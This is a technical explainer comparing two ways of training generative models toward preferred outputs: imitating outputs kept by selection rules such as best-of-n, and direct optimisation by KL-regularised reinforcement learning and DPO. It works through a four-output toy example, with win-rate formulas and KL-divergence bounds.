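# Imitating selected outputs versus optimising a generative model for preferences directly

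## Two ways to make a generative model produce preferred outputs

A generative model is a computer model that produces new outputs, such as text, images, molecules or gene sequences. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible outputs, which usually depends on an input called the prompt. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a map from each prompt to a distribution over complete responses. The model answers a question by drawing one response at random from that distribution. A base model, trained on a large body of existing text or images, produces outputs that broadly resemble its training data, but it has no particular tendency to produce the ones people want.

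Preference training tries to make a generative model more likely to produce preferred outputs, and there are two broad ways to do it. Selection and imitation samples outputs from the base model, keeps the preferred ones and trains the model to make them likely. Direct optimisation trains the model on an objective that includes the preference signal, as reinforcement learning does. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes selection as the most basic technique in the field and reinforcement learning as requiring a far larger investment in infrastructure. That investment is hard to justify if selection and imitation produces the same result.

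### From judgements to rewards

Developers usually collect preferences by showing a person two outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces offer a scale of up to eight points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training. Users of image generators supply similar data through ordinary use. Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures for each request and records which one the user selects. Because comparisons are relative, the chosen answer can be false if the other one is worse, as Lambert points out.

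For some tasks, a program called a verifier can judge the outputs. As defined in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), a verifier checks the final answer in an output against the known correct answer and assigns a score, typically 1 or 0. For computer code, the verifier may run the code against a set of tests.

A comparison concerns one pair, while most training methods need a number for each output. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supplies the link. It gives every output i a reward r(i) and assumes that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

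P(i beats j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the probability that one beats the other is 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to 0.73, two points to 0.88 and three points to 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. To fit the rewards, developers usually take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to minimise −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the collected comparisons. The resulting reward model can then score outputs that no person has seen.

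The formula makes a strong assumption. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778. (The odds multiply, so 1.5 times 2.33 is 3.5, and 3.5/4.5 is 0.778.) Real judges' preferences need not follow this rule, so a single score per output fits some preferences better than others. Zhang and Ranganath trained two kinds of preference predictor on the labels of a reference judge. One was a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores each output separately, and the other took both outputs as input together. On OpenAssistant, a dataset whose annotators had ranked the answers in a single order, the reward model was more accurate, at 82.8% against 80.5%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which has no such global ranking, the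 reward model was less accurate, at 81.4% against 85.2%.

### One prompt, four outputs

A toy case makes the rest easier to follow. Take one prompt with four possible outputs, and suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Chance of beating a random base output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.70 |
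| D | 0.1 | 3 | 0.84 |

The base model produces the worst output most often and the best one least often, and its average reward is 1. The last column is calculated from the other two. For output D, it is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. The terms cover A, B, C and D in turn, and each multiplies the probability that D is compared with that output by the probability that D wins. The final 0.5 is for D against itself.

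The win rate of one model over another is the probability that a judge prefers an output of the first to an output of the second, averaged over prompts. Against the base model, it is the average of the last column, weighted by the model's output probabilities. A model with the base probabilities reversed, from 0.1 for A up to 0.4 for D, has a win rate of 0.1 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.68. A model that always produces D has the highest possible win rate, 0.84, which is below 1 because the judge is noisy and the base model sometimes produces D as well.

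Zhang and Ranganath give a reason to prefer win rate to other evaluations based on comparisons. They prove that only win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, meets two conditions. First, when the prompt and both competing outputs are fixed, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's output. Second, it must weight each prompt and each output by how often it occurs. The proof covers only evaluations based on comparisons. Where a verifier exists, the fraction of correct answers is also a good measure.

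### Imitation, and the distance between distributions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given example outputs. Its loss is the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the examples for the toy prompt contain D three times and C once. The base model gives D a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.2, so its loss is (3 × 2.30 + 1.61)/4 = 2.13, using natural logarithms. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 when the model matches the frequencies in the examples, 0.75 for D and 0.25 for C. SFT therefore moves the model towards the mixture of outputs in the examples, regardless of their quality.

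The gap between the two losses, 1.57, is the KL divergence from the examples to the base model. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the sum, over all outputs, of P × log(P/Q), and it measures how badly Q approximates P. With the examples as P and the base model as Q, it is 0.25 × log(0.25/0.2) + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.1) = 1.57. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising this divergence. Swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite, because the base model produces A and B, which do not appear in the examples.

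### The two procedures

Selection and imitation runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts and sample several outputs for each from the base model.
2. Score every output with a reward model or a verifier.
3. Keep the preferred outputs and throw the rest away.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept outputs with the ordinary SFT loss.
5. If desired, sample from the new model and begin again.

Fine-tuning on outputs selected by a verifier or a reward threshold is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Implementations differ in how many outputs they sample and which they keep. Lambert reports that successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, and distinguishes keeping the best output for each prompt from keeping the best outputs overall, which can mean keeping two answers to one prompt and none to another. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the RFT baseline samples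 five answers per question, keeps one correct answer at random, drops the questions with no correct answer, and repeats the cycle for up to 15 rounds. Chaudhry instead sampled 192 answers per prompt once, from the base model, and kept every distinct correct one. On 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard for the base model, only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from the hard ones. Keeping one answer per question gives every solved question the same weight, whereas keeping all of them fills the training set mostly with answers to problems the model already handled well.

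The basic form of direct optimisation is the policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning update that goes back to an algorithm named REINFORCE (1992).

1. Sample a batch of outputs from the current model.
2. Score every output.
3. Change the model's parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of each sampled output, multiplied by that output's reward.
4. Discard the batch, sample a new one from the updated model, and continue.

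Suppose four draws for the toy prompt give A, B, A and C. Selecting the single best output keeps only C, and SFT then makes C more likely. The policy gradient uses all four draws, with weights 0, 1, 0 and 2, so it raises the probability of C a lot and B a little, and A becomes less likely because B and C gain probability. This batch gives neither procedure any information about D, which was not drawn.

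"Direct" does not mean that the model gets there in a single gradient step. Chaudhry compared RFT with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, and GRPO took 300 gradient steps, each on 64 freshly sampled outputs. Single-round RFT took between 1,664 and 6,920. Nor does "direct" rule out a reward model in the middle. What it excludes is a selected dataset that stands between the preference and the model, so that the model sees the preference only through the examples somebody kept. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model, also counts: it trains on a fixed set of pairs, but its loss concerns the contrast between the preferred and the rejected output, and imitation of the preferred one is no part of it. (Lambert uses "direct" more narrowly, for DPO and its relatives only.)

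Several methods have used imitation. Reward-weighted regression (2007) fitted a robot's controller to its own past actions, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Expert iteration (2017) trained a neural network to imitate the moves that a search procedure found in the board game Hex. STaR (2022) fine-tuned a language model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead optimised for preferences directly, using human comparisons to train game-playing agents by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was later used to train ChatGPT.

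Developers also combine the two. DeepSeek R1's developers began training the reasoning model, released in January 2025, with SFT on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples from an earlier model that had undergone reinforcement learning. They then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

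### The argument that the two routes are equivalent

If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the incorrect outputs drop out of the policy gradient, leaving the SFT update on the correct outputs, up to a scale factor. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes STaR and its successors as reward-weighted SFT, the method obtained by removing the negatively rewarded examples from the data. The formulas therefore give some reason to think that imitating selected outputs and optimising for reward are equivalent, but similar updates at one step are not nearly enough to show that two training methods are. The full argument for equivalence needs five premises.

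1. Selecting preferred outputs produces the distribution that direct optimisation aims at.
2. Imitating the selected outputs reproduces that distribution in the model.
3. Rejected outputs add nothing that the kept ones do not already supply.
4. Where one round leaves the model short of the target, repeating the cycle supplies whatever further shift it needs.
5. Direct optimisation reaches its own target.

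Versions of the first premise appear in print as settled fact. For example, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that fine-tuning on the best of many samples moves a model towards the optimal policy without the instability of online reinforcement learning. The premise means little unless the objective is specified, because a model that always produces D and a model that only leans towards D are optimal for different objectives.

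The second premise is exactly true in the toy case, where SFT can set all four probabilities freely. SFT cannot do this with a neural network trained on a limited number of examples.

The closest thing to a published derivation of the third is in *RL in Name Only?* (2025). It starts from the GRPO objective with right-or-wrong rewards spread evenly over the tokens of a response, removes the KL penalty, assumes that the model has changed little since it produced the samples, and arrives at something close to repeated SFT on filtered data. The result is a form of weighted supervised learning, but it uses both positively and negatively labelled responses, so the derivation does not justify discarding the negative ones.

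Under the fourth premise, a round that falls short is a reason to run another, so the argument can withstand serious problems with the first premise as long as repeated rounds keep improving the model.

The fifth premise concerns whether direct optimisation can reach its target in practice. With right-or-wrong rewards, as Huang and colleagues note, the sampled policy gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. Progress therefore depends on what the current model still produces, and a target that exists in theory may be very hard to reach. If this premise fails, the two methods are unequal and selection may be better.

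The following sections test each premise separately. The report then considers a problem that the argument does not address. Both approaches assume that the reward model or verifier is correct, but either may fail to reflect what people want.

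## What selecting preferred outputs does to the distribution

The first premise of the argument for equivalence is that selection produces the distribution that direct optimisation aims at. Testing it requires knowing how the kept outputs are distributed. Every selection rule changes the base distribution in the same general way. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of output y, and let a(y) be the chance that a draw of y survives selection. The kept outputs then have the distribution

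q(y) = p(y) × a(y) / α

where α, the acceptance rate, is the fraction of all draws that survive. SFT with unlimited examples, model capacity and training would reproduce q exactly, so q is the target distribution of selection and imitation. Selection rules differ only in a(y).

### Four selection rules

A verifier sets a(y) to 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones. The kept distribution is therefore the base distribution restricted to correct outputs, with each probability divided by α. If a verifier accepts C and D in the toy example, α is 0.3, and their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. C is still twice as likely as D, even though D has the higher reward, because a(y) is 1 for every accepted output. A reward threshold also preserves the relative probabilities of the outputs it accepts.

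Another rule is to draw two outputs from the base model and keep the one a judge prefers. A draw of y survives with probability h(y), the chance that it beats a random base output, counting a tie as half a win. Half of all draws survive, so the kept distribution is 2 × p(y) × h(y), as Zhang and Ranganath derive. For the Bradley-Terry judge of the previous section, h is 0.31, 0.51, 0.70 and 0.84, which gives kept probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.17. The shift is modest, partly because this judge sometimes picks the worse output.

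Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because a reward model gives each output a fixed score, best-of-2 is the pair rule with a judge that always picks the higher-scoring output. Let F(y) be the probability that a base output has a reward no higher than y's. The best of n draws has a reward no higher than y's only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs share a reward, the probability of keeping y is F(y)ⁿ − F(y′)ⁿ, where y′ is the output with the next-lower reward.

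In the toy example, F is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for A, B, C and D. The squares are 0.16, 0.49, 0.81 and 1, and the successive differences, starting from 0, give best-of-2 probabilities of 0.16, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.19. Best-of-2 therefore multiplies the probability of A by 0.4, B by 1.1, C by 1.6 and D by 1.9.

The last rule draws M outputs and keeps the top K, so its acceptance rate is K/M. It keeps an output if fewer than K of the others rank above it.

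| Rule | A | B | C | D | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no selection | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Verifier that accepts C and D | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Winner of a pair, Bradley-Terry judge | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Top 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Best-of-2 and top 2 of 4 both use two draws per kept output, but top 2 of 4 shifts the distribution further. It can keep two good outputs from the same batch, whereas best-of-2 might pair them and discard one. If the judge is noise-free and draws almost never repeat, the win rate of top K of M against the base model is 1 − (K+1)/(2(M+1)). That is 0.67 for best-of-2, 0.70 for top 2 of 4 and 0.72 for top 4 of 8. As the batch grows, the win rate approaches 0.75, the same as keeping only outputs whose reward is above the base model's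 median.

### How much pairs can improve the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath prove an exact formula for the pair rule. If both members of each pair come from the base model, the target distribution of SFT on the winners has a win rate against the base model of

0.5 + 2 × Var[h(y)]

where the variance is taken over the base model's own outputs for a prompt and then averaged over prompts.

The win rate of any distribution q is the sum of q(y) × h(y) over all outputs. Substituting 2 × p(y) × h(y) for q(y) gives twice the average of h² under the base model. The average of h must be 0.5, because two draws from the same model are equally likely to beat each other. The variance of h is therefore the average of h² minus 0.25, so the win rate equals 0.5 plus twice the variance.

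With a noise-free judge, h is 0.20, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95 in the toy example. B, for instance, beats A, which has probability 0.4, and gets half credit for ties with itself, which have probability 0.3, so its h is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. The average of h² is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.3025 + 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.9025 = 0.325. Subtracting the squared mean of h, 0.25, gives a variance of 0.075, and the win rate is 0.65. Using the Bradley-Terry judge both to choose the winners and to measure the result lowers the variance to 0.034 and the win rate to 0.57. SFT roughly matched the formula's predictions in Zhang and Ranganath's own experiments, which a later section describes.

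This win rate cannot exceed 2/3, whatever the outputs or the judge. If we draw three outputs from the base model and compare each pair once, the average of h² is the chance that a particular one beats both of the others. At most one output can do that, and all three have the same chance, so the chance is at most 1/3. The win rate is twice that chance, so it is at most 2/3. This holds for noisy judges, and for judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A noise-free judge with a consistent ranking reaches 2/3 when the model has so many possible outputs that ties are negligible. In that case h is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its variance is 1/12.

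SFT on the winners of pairs is seriously limited in how far it can raise the win rate. In the toy example, a model that always produces D has a win rate of 0.95 under the noise-free judge. SFT on the winners reaches only 0.65, even with unlimited data and perfect training, because at that point the model already matches the distribution of its examples. Raising the win rate further requires a different selection rule or another round of selection and training.

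### Why strict filters and varied samples help

Zhang and Ranganath generalise the formula to any filter, including a random one. If a(y) is the chance that the filter keeps a draw of y, the win rate after SFT is

0.5 + Cov[a(y), h(y)] / α

The covariance measures how strongly the filter favours outputs that tend to win comparisons. As before, the win rate is the average of a × h under the base model, divided by α, and the average of a × h is the covariance plus α × 0.5. For the pair rule, a equals h and α is 0.5, so the gain over 0.5 is again twice the variance. A filter that selects without regard to quality has zero covariance, so it doesn't improve the win rate however many outputs it discards.

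Reward thresholds of increasing strictness show how the two parts of the fraction interact. All the win rates below are for the noise-free judge.

| Kept outputs | Acceptance rate | Covariance | Win rate | Average draws per kept output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| C and D | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| D only | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 10 |

The covariance falls as the threshold rises, because a filter that rejects almost everything treats most outputs the same. The acceptance rate falls faster, so the win rate still increases. However, the formula assumes unlimited examples, and a stricter filter leaves fewer of them. From 1,000 draws, the loosest of these filters would keep about 600 examples and the strictest about 100.

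The covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of a and h. If all the base model's outputs are about equally good, h barely varies and no filter can gain much. Suppose the base model produces A with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. The variance of h is then only 0.007, and SFT on the winners of pairs has a win rate of 0.51. A filter that keeps only D would still reach 0.995, but it would need 100 draws for each example. With more varied samples, the same improvement takes far fewer draws.

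Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend collecting preferences on more diverse outputs. They suggest that greater diversity may explain the success of Li and colleagues (2023), who used backtranslation (generating text in reverse) to build a larger pool of responses than the model's original generations, then filtered it. However, outputs that differ in wording but win equally often add nothing to the variance of h.

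### Guarantees for best-of-n

Best-of-n becomes stricter as n grows, and three bounds limit how far it can move the model. One is that its win rate against the base model is at most n/(n+1), which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves for a noise-free reward. If we draw n+1 outputs and give n to best-of-n and the last to the base model, each is equally likely to be the best, so the base model's output wins with probability 1/(n+1) if there are no ties. Ties only lower the win rate of best-of-n. For n = 2, the bound is again 2/3.

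Best-of-n also cannot make any output more than n times as likely, because in the general form of the kept distribution a(y) is at most 1 and the acceptance rate is 1/n. The same reasoning gives a maximum factor of 2 for the pair rule, M/K for top K of M, and 1/α for a verifier. These bounds hold regardless of the reward's quality, which makes them useful for limiting rare harmful outputs, as a later section explains.

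The remaining bound concerns the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the base distribution. Developers often use this divergence to measure how much of the base model's other behaviour a training method puts at risk. Because no output becomes more than n times likelier, the divergence is at most log n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, obtain this simple bound as a special case of a result about a randomised version of best-of-n. A tighter bound is

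log n − (n − 1)/n

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, analyse an idealised case in which this expression is exact. They treat outputs as a continuum in which no single output has a positive probability and no two share a reward. If the base model's outputs are ranked from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, best-of-n multiplies the density at rank v by n × vⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the kept outputs, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log v. Each kept output has the highest of n random ranks, so the average of log v is −1/n and the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The win rate is also exactly n/(n+1) in this case.

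Earlier papers, including influential work on summarisation and on reward models, used the expression as the actual KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound for a model with a finite set of outputs, such as a language model with a limit on response length. In the toy example, the KL divergence of best-of-2 is

0.16 × log(0.16/0.4) + 0.33 × log(0.33/0.3) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.2) + 0.19 × log(0.19/0.1) = 0.157

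whereas the expression gives log 2 − 0.5 = 0.193. The discrepancy arises because a real output covers a range of ranks. Output A, for example, occupies every rank from 0 to 0.4. In the continuous case, best-of-2 would multiply the density by nearly 0 at the bottom of that range and by 0.8 at the top. A is a single output, so its probability can only change by the average factor, 0.4. Averaging away the differences within the range reduces the divergence, and A accounts for most of the gap in this example.

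The gap between the expression log n − (n − 1)/n and the actual KL divergence can become arbitrarily large. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the probability of selecting the better output approaches 1, and the KL divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69. The expression keeps growing, and reaches 3.6 at n = 100. The toy example follows the same pattern.

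| n | Probability of D | Win rate | Bound n/(n+1) | KL divergence | Bound log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.157 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.587 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.871 | 0.889 | 1.124 | 1.204 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.985 | 2.293 | 3.175 |

For long responses, the correction usually matters little. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the base model's most likely output. A response of several hundred words may have a tiny probability, so the n draws are almost certainly all different and the expression is nearly exact. The correction matters for prompts with one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the expression was already loose at about n = 20. Because the expression overstates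 the divergence, published comparisons that relied on it made best-of-n look worse than it was. More recent work, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses the expression as a bound.

In ordinary practice, with the 10 to 30 draws per prompt that Lambert reports, the bounds limit the win rate to at most 0.91 for 10 draws and 0.97 for 30, and the KL divergence to at most 1.4 and 2.4 respectively. Raising the win-rate limit from 0.9 to 0.99 requires increasing n from 9 to 99.

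A reward threshold often needs fewer draws than best-of-n to obtain a high reward, but it moves the model further from the base for the same win rate. If the threshold keeps a fraction α of outputs, the KL divergence is log(1/α), and the noise-free win rate is 1 − α/2 when the threshold cuts cleanly between outputs. In the toy example, keeping B, C and D gives a win rate of 0.70 and a divergence of 0.51, at 1.7 draws per kept output. Best-of-3 has a higher win rate (0.73) and a lower divergence (0.39), but it needs three draws. Beirami and colleagues found the same trade-off in their examples. The best rule therefore depends on whether reducing sampling or preserving the base model's behaviour matters more.

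### What selection cannot supply

If the base model gives an output zero probability, every selection rule does too. A neural network trained on the kept outputs may generalise and produce something good that the base model never would, but selection provides no examples of it. If an output is rare but possible, the ratio bound limits how much selection can raise its probability. For example, best-of-100 can raise the probability of an excellent answer from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand.

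The limit is hard to notice from the kept outputs alone. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model has five possible outputs, and the best has a probability of only 0.0001. As n grows, best-of-n first concentrates on the second-best output, and its KL divergence soon levels off, as if more draws would make no further difference. The divergence rises again only at around n = 10,000, when the best output begins to appear among the draws.

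*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this dependence by counting how many outputs a procedure must sample and score. It shows that the quality achievable with an imperfect reward model depends on the base model's coverage of good outputs. Coverage is measured as the ratio of an ideal model's probability for an output to the base model's, averaged over the ideal model's outputs, so a lower number is better. If the ideal model always produces D, the coverage in the toy example is 1/0.1 = 10, which is also the average number of draws needed to find D once. Ten draws include D with probability 0.65, and raising that to 0.9 takes 22 draws.

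Some prompts need many more draws than others to produce a correct answer. The average is two draws when the verifier accepts half of the answers to a prompt, and a thousand when it accepts one in a thousand. If a developer draws 30 answers for each prompt, a prompt of the second kind has only a 3% chance of contributing any examples.

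## What direct optimisation aims at, and when the two targets agree

If the average reward were all that mattered, the best model in the toy example would produce nothing but D. Developers usually want to keep more of the base model than that, so the standard objective for direct optimisation includes a penalty for moving away from it:

average reward − β × KL(q‖p)

Here q is the model in training, p is the base model and β is the penalty for each unit of divergence. If β is 1, the base model scores 1, because its average reward is 1 and its divergence from itself is zero. A model that always produces D has an average reward of 3 and a divergence of log 10, so it scores only 0.70. The best model lies between the two.

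### The tilted distribution

An exact formula for the optimum follows from rewriting the objective. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty combine into a single sum over outputs:

−β × Σ q(y) × log[ q(y) / (p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Let Z be their total, and define

t(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

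The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(q‖t). Only the second term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the unique optimum is q = t, the tilted distribution. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that tilted distributions also maximise reward when the developer instead sets a fixed limit on the divergence.

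For β = 1, the four base probabilities in the toy example are multiplied by 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. The products are 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01, and dividing them by their total, 4.70, gives the last row below. The win rates are for the noise-free judge.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from base | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
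| Best-of-2 | 0.160 | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.190 | 1.54 | 0.157 | 0.650 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 1.55 | 0.141 | 0.643 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.536 | 0.770 |

Best-of-2 is similar to the tilted distribution with β = 2, but it produces less of A and D and more of the two outputs in the middle. The tilted distribution has a slightly higher average reward and a lower divergence from the base model. Lowering β to about 1.9 raises its divergence to 0.157, the same as best-of-2, and its average reward to 1.58, compared with 1.54 for best-of-2. No distribution can have a higher average reward than a tilted one without diverging further from the base model.

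For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice. Policy-gradient training avoids computing Z by subtracting β × log(q(y)/p(y)) from the reward of each sampled output. This lowers the reward for outputs that the trained model already makes much more likely than the base model does.

### How DPO uses the same formula

The loss for DPO comes from running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of probabilities:

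r(y) = β × log(t(y)/p(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the last term cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, q, in place of t. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, it minimises

−log[ 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) ], where m = β × log(q(w)/p(w)) − β × log(q(l)/p(l))

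This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with β × log(q/p) in place of the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same derivation.

In the toy example, training starts with q = p, so m is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Under the tilted distribution with β = 1, D is 4.27 times as likely as under the base model, and C is 1.57 times as likely. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 1, which is D's lead over C in reward, so the predicted chance that D beats C is 0.73, the correct value. The average loss for pairs of C and D is then 0.58, and it cannot fall further because the judge is noisy.

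The derivation assumes that the comparisons cover all the outputs. If every pair in the dataset compared C with D, the loss would fix the ratio of their probabilities but leave the probabilities of A and B unconstrained. DPO therefore targets the tilted distribution only where the data determine it.

### A selection rule with exactly the same target

The first premise of the argument for equivalence, that selection and direct optimisation have the same target, is exactly true for one selection rule. Draw an output from the base model and keep it with probability

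exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest possible reward. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate the classical result that the kept outputs follow the tilted distribution. It follows at once from the general formula for selection, because the acceptance probability is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). SFT on these outputs, with unlimited data and capacity, has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

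With β = 1, the rule always keeps D and keeps C, B and A with probabilities 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. It accepts 23% of all draws, so each accepted example takes 4.3 draws on average. Real tasks can require far more draws. If most outputs are ten points below the maximum, the rule keeps about one in 22,000 of them. The developer also has to know the maximum reward.

An approximation that takes less computation draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by a fraction of at most M/(M + n), where M is one less than the average number of draws that exact rejection sampling needs per kept output. For the toy example, with its rewards rescaled and β adjusted to match, M is 3.3, so the shortfall is at most 25% with 10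 draws and 3% with 100. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) similarly reweights 8,192 base-model responses to each prompt to study reinforcement learning without running it.

### Other selection rules optimise a reshaped reward

Developers more often use best-of-n or keep the top few of a batch. Anil and colleagues prove that such rules produce a tilted distribution for a different reward. If a draw of y survives with probability a(y), the distribution of kept outputs is proportional to p(y) × a(y), or p(y) × exp(log a(y)), so the new reward is β × log a(y). When better outputs are more likely to survive, this reward ranks outputs in the same order as the original one.

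If ties are negligible, y wins a comparison between two draws with probability F(y), the fraction of base outputs that it outranks, so the reshaped reward is β × log F(y). For best-of-n it is (n − 1) times as large. (Anil and colleagues print n instead of n − 1 for this case, but their general formula gives n − 1.) For the top K of M draws, it is β times the logarithm of

Σ C(M−1, k) × F(y)^(M−1−k) × (1 − F(y))^k, summed over k from 0 to K − 1

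where C(M−1, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the other draws rank above y.

In the toy example, the true reward rises by one point at each step from A to B to C to D. With β = 2, best-of-2 behaves as if those steps were 2.0, 0.75 and 0.34 points. This reshaping makes it much better at avoiding the worst output, A, than at favouring the best, D.

The result is weaker evidence for equivalence than it may seem, because any distribution q that produces only outputs the base model p can produce is optimal for some KL-regularised reward. That reward is β × log(q/p), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Even a filter that kept the worst outputs would maximise a reward of this kind, though not the intended one. Whether the two targets agree therefore depends on how far the reshaped reward differs from the original.

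The main difference is that F depends only on the order of the rewards, so best-of-n and top-K selection ignore their size, while tilting takes it into account. If D's reward rises from 3 to 6, the best-of-2 distribution does not change, but D's probability under the tilted distribution with β = 2 rises from 0.24 to 0.58. Tilting is better if the sizes are meaningful, because a large improvement then counts for more than a slight one. If only the order is reliable, selecting by rank loses no useful information.

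Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, exploit this insensitivity to the scale of the reward. They use reinforcement learning to minimise the reverse KL divergence from the model to the best-of-n distribution. A simplified version of their objective, which is a lower bound on it, is

(n − 1) × average of log F(y) − KL(q‖p)

Here n − 1 has the same role as 1/β in the standard objective. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, they compared fine-tuning methods on two plots of quality against divergence from the base model. In both plots, their method produced half of the points on the best available trade-off curve. A developer can therefore aim for the same target as selection while training by direct optimisation.

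### When best-of-n and tilting agree

The two targets agree at their extremes. When n = 1 and β is very large, both are the base distribution, and as n grows and β shrinks, both concentrate on the output with the highest reward. For values in between, the strongest result is an asymptotic theorem by Yang and colleagues. It makes the simplifying assumptions that the base model draws every token (a word or piece of a word) independently from the same distribution, and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

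Let m be the response length and δ the divergence allowed per token, and set n = exp(mδ). Then, by the theorem, the KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilted distribution, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows.

1. The divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n, which is mδ, so both methods have the same budget.
2. In a long response, the reward depends on how often each token appears. The token frequencies in the best of exp(mδ) responses converge to those of the tilted distribution, so the average rewards per token converge as well.
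3. If a distribution stays within the budget and its average reward is within ε of the tilted distribution's, its KL divergence to the tilted distribution is at most ε/β.

The third step also applies to short outputs. In the toy example with β = 1.9, the average reward of best-of-2 is 0.043 lower than that of the tilted distribution, so the divergence between them is 0.043/1.9, or about 0.023.

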